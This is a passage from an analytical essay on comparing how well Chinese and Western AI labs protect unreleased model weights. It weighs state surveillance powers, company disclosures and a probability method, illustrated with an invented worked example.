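| Can the company contest it? | It can complain, but no known case has blocked an intelligence demand | Yes, in court, if there is a formal order | Yes, by ministerial review or before a tribunal |
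| Can it speak publicly? | Not about intelligence work | Often not about surveillance orders; usually yes about other disputes | Not about a notice, without permission |
| Has a company survived refusing? | No public example | Yes, though some have lost or closed | Yes, by withdrawing a product |

China's foreign ministry argued in 2019 that requiring companies to help intelligence agencies is normal international practice and that Western countries have similar laws. Much of this is true. An American company that receives a Section 702 directive must comply and keep the directive secret, and an FBI official can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. Foreigners have particular reason to agree, because Section 702 exists to collect their messages. American law gives little protection from the NSA to a German engineer who pastes a design into an American chatbot.

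Western companies can challenge government orders in court, and some have, but this right can make little difference to the outcome. Yahoo, for example, fought an American surveillance order in 2008. It faced the threat of fines of $250,000 a day and lost, and the public did not see most of the documents until 2014.

Apple did better in 2016, when a judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused in an open letter and challenged the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. Apple remained one of the world's most valuable companies. After the *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. It also challenged the order, and the tribunal rejected the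 government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best comparison for an AI developer. The company refused a demand from the country's most powerful customer, explained its reasons publicly, and then won in one court and lost in another. Refusing was expensive, but by December the same government was consulting Anthropic about its discoveries in cryptography. Yang found no Chinese company that had publicly resisted the security services and stayed in the country. On this evidence, the reply to Beijing is right about formal orders. The possibility of a public lawsuit gives officials a reason to ask for less and makes secret access more likely to come out eventually, even though Western judges do not always stop the state.

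The difference is much smaller for requests that never become orders. The NSA's reported pause had no published legal basis, so a lab that disliked it had nothing to appeal against. The labs also had reasons to cooperate, since they need export licences and the government's goodwill, and the Commerce Department had recently shown what it could do to Anthropic. Chinese founders who depend on official approvals are in a similar position.

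If the NSA's proposals became binding rules, the labs and their researchers could challenge them in court. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued over export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. An appeals panel sided with him in 1999, and the government relaxed the rules before the case ended.

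## How to compare security across the two systems

Any comparison of two labs has to begin with what each one does to protect itself. Developers in both systems describe their security controls, sometimes at length, but seldom disclose how much they spend on them or how many people work on them.

### What developers publish about their own security

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, has to publish more than a private company does. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists encryption, access control, audits of system activity and regular backups. The company also has data protection officers, trains its employees in security and stores Chinese and foreign users' personal data separately. The report's pages on information security give no security budget or count of security staff, and they deal mainly with user data. Encrypting account records does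 not stop someone from copying a model's weights, so these pages are of little help to an analyst assessing how secure MiniMax's next model is.

Other details in the report are more useful. MiniMax rents its computing power and avoids owning hardware. It vets cloud companies before using them, monitors them afterwards and sets out their security duties in contracts. If its weights sit on rented servers, the rental price includes part of the cost of guarding them, and that part would not appear in a security budget even if MiniMax published one. Renting also means another company's staff run the machines.

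MiniMax had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025. Voluntary turnover was 9.6% among men and 6.1% among women, so roughly 35 people left during the year, taking their knowledge of the company's work with them. For an analyst interested in the security of training methods, that number may be more useful than a list of encryption tools.

MiniMax also reported no material data breaches in 2025, and no involvement with data that regulators class as important or core. The lack of reported breaches is weak evidence, since a company can report only the breaches it has noticed and considers material. MiniMax's statement about important and core data suggests that the Data Security Law's stricter duties did not apply to its unreleased weights that year.

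The share offerings give amounts of money, but none for security. Zhipu planned to spend 70% of its proceeds on research and development of general-purpose models, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI seeks up to 640 million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). MiniMax expected to raise about $490 million after costs and to put around 90% of it into research and development, according to Liao's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (2025). Either sum could include the pay of engineers who secure the training machines, so the lack of a separate line for security doesn't show that a company spends nothing on it.

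On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies submit before selling shares to the public. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. The company also acknowledged that its measures for complying with export controls had sometimes failed and that outsiders had got around them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It can therefore afford nearly any security that money can buy, but these figures don't show how much it has bought. Neither commentator lists a security budget among the filing's main points, though the full document may include one.

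Companies warn about spying partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. A warning that spies want a lab's model weights isn't evidence that the weights are badly guarded, and a lab that admits to security failures may simply be more candid than one that doesn't.

Western developers' safety frameworks come closer to what an analyst needs. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic estimated that its stricter security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees. When it adopted that standard for a model in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights, and said they were aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's framework ties certain dangerous model capabilities to security levels on RAND's scale. These documents give targets and descriptions but don't report spending.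 The 5–10% figure is an estimate of what the standard requires, and Anthropic could have had more or fewer people working on security.

The same share of MiniMax's staff would be about 21 to 42 people. That doesn't mean MiniMax has or needs a team that size. A small company that rents its servers and publishes many of its weights has different security needs, and salaries differ between Shanghai and San Francisco, so neither headcounts nor budgets can be compared directly.

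Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that Zhipu signed the corporate pledges made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed them too. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights, but the pledges don't specify how much.

| Document | Money or headcount for security | What else it offers |
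|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's 2025 annual report | None in its pages on information security | Controls, mostly for user data; total staff and turnover |
| Zhipu's and MiniMax's plans for their share proceeds | No separate figure in the press reports | Large sums for research and development |
| Anthropic's registration statement | None among the main points that Zhou and Mowshowitz list | Threats to weights; cash available |
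| Anthropic's safety framework and 2025 announcement | An estimate of 5–10% of staff for one standard | Named controls and the attackers they are meant to stop |
| Seoul pledges | No amount | A promise to invest, signed by labs on both sides |

Missing disclosure is not evidence of low spending, because labs have good reasons to keep their security budgets private. The figure might help attackers and would certainly attract criticism. Chinese and Western companies also write different kinds of documents. Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in 2024. Their American company sources were model cards (technical descriptions published with a model) from three labs, while the Chinese ones included long corporate white papers. Counting the paragraphs on security in each set would therefore partly measure document length.

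Independent testing would be much better evidence than anything in a prospectus. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems seventh among the field's most important needs. They gave second place for value relative to cost to specifications for top-level red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a lab as a spy agency might. Some of the study's authors sell these services, but the rankings still suggest that the field has no agreed test an analyst could apply to both DeepSeek and OpenAI, so for now any figure for a lab's own security is an estimate.

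### The method

A comparison that includes both the state's protection and its access can proceed in five steps.

1. Choose one asset and one period, and use them for both labs.
2. For each kind of attacker, estimate the chance of theft in that period if the lab had only the controls it pays for.
3. Lower those estimates where the state supplies protection.
4. Estimate separately the chance that the home state obtains the asset.
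5. Report the result with the home state and without it.

A security comparison depends on which asset is being protected, because the same lab can protect one well and another poorly. Travel limits, for example, may protect research methods well but do almost nothing to protect model weights. There is therefore no single answer to how secure Alibaba is, but there is one to how likely someone is to steal the weights of its next model before release, even if nobody outside the company knows it.

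Step 2 should include every measure the lab pays for, whether or not a law requires it. Examples are China's police-supervised grading of computer systems and the work of complying with a US Justice Department rule of April 2025, which restricts the transfer of certain data to people and companies with links to China. Zhou says Anthropic may have to review and renegotiate contracts to comply with the rule.

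RAND's levels help at this step because a lab that meets SL3 should stop most criminals and many insiders. But they don't include a yearly probability, so the analyst has to choose one, preferably as a range, and record the reasons so others can dispute them. The baseline should assume ordinary policing on both sides, since it exists in both countries.

In step 3, the analyst should credit a measure with a reduction only if they can identify the route it closes. A provincial office that screens investors makes it harder for a hostile fund to see technical plans, but does not affect someone guessing passwords. The size of the reduction should also depend on the evidence. The range should start at zero for a legal power that nobody is known to have used for an AI lab, or for a published warning that developers may have ignored.

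The home state needs its own line because a lab's security measures work differently against it. Requiring two people to approve access can stop a thief, but both can grant it when the state makes a lawful demand. This line should cover every way the state might obtain the asset, including purchase, informal pressure or an informant. If the analyst also listed an informant planted by the home state's security service under insiders, the same event would be counted twice.

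It helps to estimate separately the chance that the home state seeks the asset in the period and the chance that it succeeds if it does. The laws give a fairly good idea of what would happen if the MSS pressed a Chinese lab for its weights, or if an American agency went to court for a Western lab's, but they are nearly useless for judging how often either state would try. A security service that can download a good open-weight model may not bother to ask for a slightly better one, and only people inside the service know whether it has asked.

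### A worked example

The following labs and figures are invented to show how the method works. The asset is the weights of an unreleased model, and the period is one year. Lab C is Chinese and lab W is Western. An employee recruited by a foreign agency counts under foreign intelligence, so "insiders" means employees who steal for themselves or for a rival company.

| Chance of theft in a year | C, own controls only | C, with state protection | W, own controls only | W, with state protection |
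|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | 30% | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Insiders | 12% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Criminals | 10% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Any of the three | 44.6% | 32.3% | 29.3% | 27.6% |

To get the bottom row, multiply the chances that each attacker fails, then subtract the result from one. For C with only its own controls, the calculation is:

1 − (0.70 × 0.88 × 0.90) = 0.446

If we count only the security the labs pay for, W's risk is about 15 percentage points lower than C's. Including state protection narrows the gap to about 5 points, because in this example C's government does much more to protect C than W's government does to protect W. An analyst who looked only at the labs' budgets would overstate W's advantage against these three attackers.

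The home state then changes the picture again. Suppose the chance of home-state access is 50% for C and 5% for W.

| Chance that anyone obtains the weights, home state included | C | W | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-state access at 50% for C and 5% for W | 66.2% | 31.2% | 35 points |
| Home-state access at 5% for both | 35.7% | 31.2% | 4.5 points |

Each lab's security is the same in both rows, and so is Chinese law. The gap grows from under 5 points to 35 only because the rows assume different chances, 50% and 5%, that the Chinese state obtains C's weights. This chance has less evidence behind it than any other number in the example, and both values are compatible with what is publicly known. If a demand succeeds nine times in ten, 50% means that the state has about a 56% chance of seeking the weights in a given year, and 5% means about a 6% chance.

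Raising W's home-state figure from 5% to 11% would make its total about the same as C's in the lower row. An analyst who thinks the American government is becoming more willing to demand access to advanced models could reasonably choose a higher figure for W, but would then have to explain why C's figure should stay at 5%.

The estimate of state protection is also uncertain, though it moves the result less. In the example, this protection cuts C's chance of losing its weights to foreign intelligence from 30% to 20%. If the MSS cut it to 10%, C's combined risk from the three kinds of attacker in the first table would be 23.9%, lower than W's 27.6%. The two labs' combined risks would be equal if C's risk from foreign intelligence were about 14%. If the MSS did nothing about foreign spies, C's combined risk would be 40.8%. A different estimate of the ministry's competence can therefore reverse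 the ranking, even before the home state is included in the calculation.

#### Attackers who are not independent

The multiplication assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently of each other, which is probably wrong. A badly configured server lets in both criminals and spies, and a lab that trains its staff poorly is exposed to every attacker. When successes cluster like this, several thefts tend to fall in the same year, and the chance of at least one theft is lower than the formula gives.

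Two extreme cases bound the possible error. If thefts by different attackers never fell in the same year, the risks would add up to 52% for C and 32% for W before state protection. If criminals and insiders succeeded only in years when foreign intelligence also did, the combined risk would equal the largest single figure, 30% for C and 20% for W. C is worse off than W in both cases, so the assumption affects the totals more than the ranking, provided the overlap is similar at the two labs.

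The estimates may also depend on each other because officials might put more effort into guarding a lab that shares its models with them. In that case, C's state protection and its home-state risk would rise together, and an analyst should avoid combining the highest estimate of protection with the lowest estimate of home-state risk.

#### Labs that publish their weights

The choice of period has a large effect when one lab publishes its weights. Suppose C releases every model four months after training it, while W keeps its models closed for at least a year. If C's risk is constant through the year, 32.3% a year comes to about 12.2% over four months:

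1 − 0.677^(1/3) ≈ 0.122

W's risk over the year remains 27.6%. C's weights are then less likely to be stolen while they are secret because they are secret for less time, although its network is no better defended than before. That is an advantage for this particular model, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted the weights kept from everybody, since C itself releases them in the fifth month. It also doesn't protect C's training methods.

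An analyst comparing the two labs should state the purpose of the comparison before choosing the period. The analyst should use the same twelve months for both labs to judge how well each can keep a secret, but use the actual period of secrecy to judge how likely a thief is to get a model before its official release.

### Who should count the home state as an attacker

The totals in the example count every loss of the weights as equally bad, so a copy held by a criminal gang counts the same as one on a ministry's server. Whether that makes sense depends on who is comparing the two systems.

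A foreign customer should usually count the developer's home state as a possible threat. The customer is mostly worried about its own data, so it needs separate estimates for that data rather than the ones made for model weights. For example, if a German engineering company is choosing between a Chinese and an American chatbot, both home states are foreign to it, and both have laws that reach its messages. Its managers may trust Washington more than Beijing, perhaps rightly, but they should then enter a lower number for the American state rather than leave it out. If the company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can leave out the developer's home state for messages that stay on its premises.

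Whether a treaty inspector should count the home state's access to a model depends on what the treaty forbids. No such treaty exists between the United States and China, but suppose the two countries agreed that their armed forces would not use models above a certain level of ability. Access by the home state would then be the breach the inspector was looking for, and a comparison that left it out would be worthless. If the treaty only required both countries to keep dangerous models away from third parties, a copy lawfully held by the MSS or the NSA would not breach it, but the inspector would still want to know about the copy because a third party could steal it.

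Owners' losses depend on what the state does with its copy of the weights. If an intelligence bureau uses it for its own analysts, the lab's sales may not suffer at all. If an official passes it to a rival, the owners may lose most of what they paid to train the model. An investor could reasonably count the home state for little in the first case and for a lot in the second, but a simple total counts it equally in both.

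Owners may also disagree about what counts as a loss. According to the cover of Anthropic's filing, a company owned by its co-founders was to hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the share sale. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Founders who object to some military uses of their model might regard unwanted government access as a serious loss even if the share price did not move, while a pension fund with the same shares might not care.

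The lab's own government will rarely count itself as an attacker. Beijing would not consider a model stolen if the MSS obtained it with proper approval, and American officials would say the same of a model that a lab gave to the NSA. For them the natural total excludes the home state, but that total omits the risk that foreign spies steal the government's own copy. If C's home state has a 50% chance of holding the weights, and foreign spies have a 10% chance of stealing them from it, the risk from this route is 5%, which raises C's total from 32.3% to 35.7%. For W, whose government has a 5% chance of holding a copy, the same calculation gives a total of 27.9%. A government that wants its AI industry to be secure therefore has a selfish reason to ask for access on the lab's servers instead of a copy.

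A lab's domestic chatbot users are in an especially hard position. A Chinese journalist and a Chinese ministry may both rely on DeepSeek, but for the journalist, the state may be the attacker that matters most. An American under investigation may be in a similar position when using ChatGPT. A company cannot be secure for all its users in the same sense, so a published comparison should state whose losses it counts.

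### How comparisons go wrong

Putting a dollar value on state protection and adding it to the lab's budget would distort the comparison. For example, if 300 of C's researchers need permission to travel and W pays comparable people $1 million each to stay, an analyst could credit C with $300 million of free security. That invented sum would far exceed C's real budget, yet C would be no better defended against a foreign agency breaking in over the internet. The exit controls belong in the estimates of risk from insiders and foreign intelligence. Their effect there is limited because they can't reduce a risk below zero, whereas a dollar value has no upper limit.

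If the payments to W's researchers really do keep people from leaving, the analyst should lower W's insider estimate to match.

Double counting is most likely when nobody knows who is responsible for a measure. At DeepSeek, the reported collection of passports may have been the company's idea or the state's. In the example, travel limits and similar measures halve C's insider risk from 12% to 6%. Suppose the analyst lowers the figure to 6% in step 2, assuming that the lab took the passports itself, then halves it again in step 3 because officials approve foreign trips. The insider risk becomes 3%, and C's combined risk becomes 30.2% instead of 32.3%. That two-point error is nearly half of the gap between the two labs. Listing each measure in a single row, with a column for who pays, prevents this. When the payer is unknown, the measure can go in either step, but not both.

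State help also cannot replace basic controls. Counterintelligence officers may catch a foreign agent who is cultivating an engineer, but they will not stop somebody from leaving a database open without a password, as happened at DeepSeek. Suppose C's managers relied on the MSS and let their ordinary security slip, so that the risk from criminals rose from 10% to 25%. Even with everything the state does for it, C's combined risk would then be 43.6%, almost exactly what it was with no state protection. The usefulness of the state's help also depends on lab-funded controls. For example, a warning about a hacking tool is useful only if the lab has kept logs that it can search for the tool.

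The most common mistake is probably to apply the access test to only one side. Adding the home state to C alone gives 66.2% against 27.6%, a gap of nearly 39 points, while the full comparison gives 35. The error is small here because the two home-state figures are far apart, but it becomes serious when they are close. If both were 5%, leaving out the American state would raise C's apparent disadvantage from 4.5 points to about 8. The same mistake can also favour C. An analyst who credited Chinese counterintelligence but ignored the FBI would compare 32.3% with 29.3% and understate the gap.

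A subtler form of this mistake is to use different standards of evidence for the two countries. An analyst can easily treat the National Intelligence Law as proof that Beijing has a lab's weights, but ask for documents before believing anything similar about Washington. An analyst who distrusts American power may do the reverse, treating US surveillance statutes as proof while demanding a signed order from the MSS. Either could fill in both columns of the table and believe the comparison was fair.

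Siddiqui and colleagues took precautions against this kind of bias when they compared how American and Chinese documents describe AI risks. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted passages into the same categories for both countries. Two of them then judged each case of overlap independently and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They did not formally measure how often their coders agreed, and they studied what governments and companies write about AI, not how well labs guard their models. But the procedure would suit a security comparison. Two people could write down the evidence for each lab, remove the country names and ask a third to assign the probabilities. The third person would often guess which country was which, but the exercise would still force the first two to describe Chinese and American legal powers in the same words, and to notice when they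 were comparing a law in one country with an event in the other.
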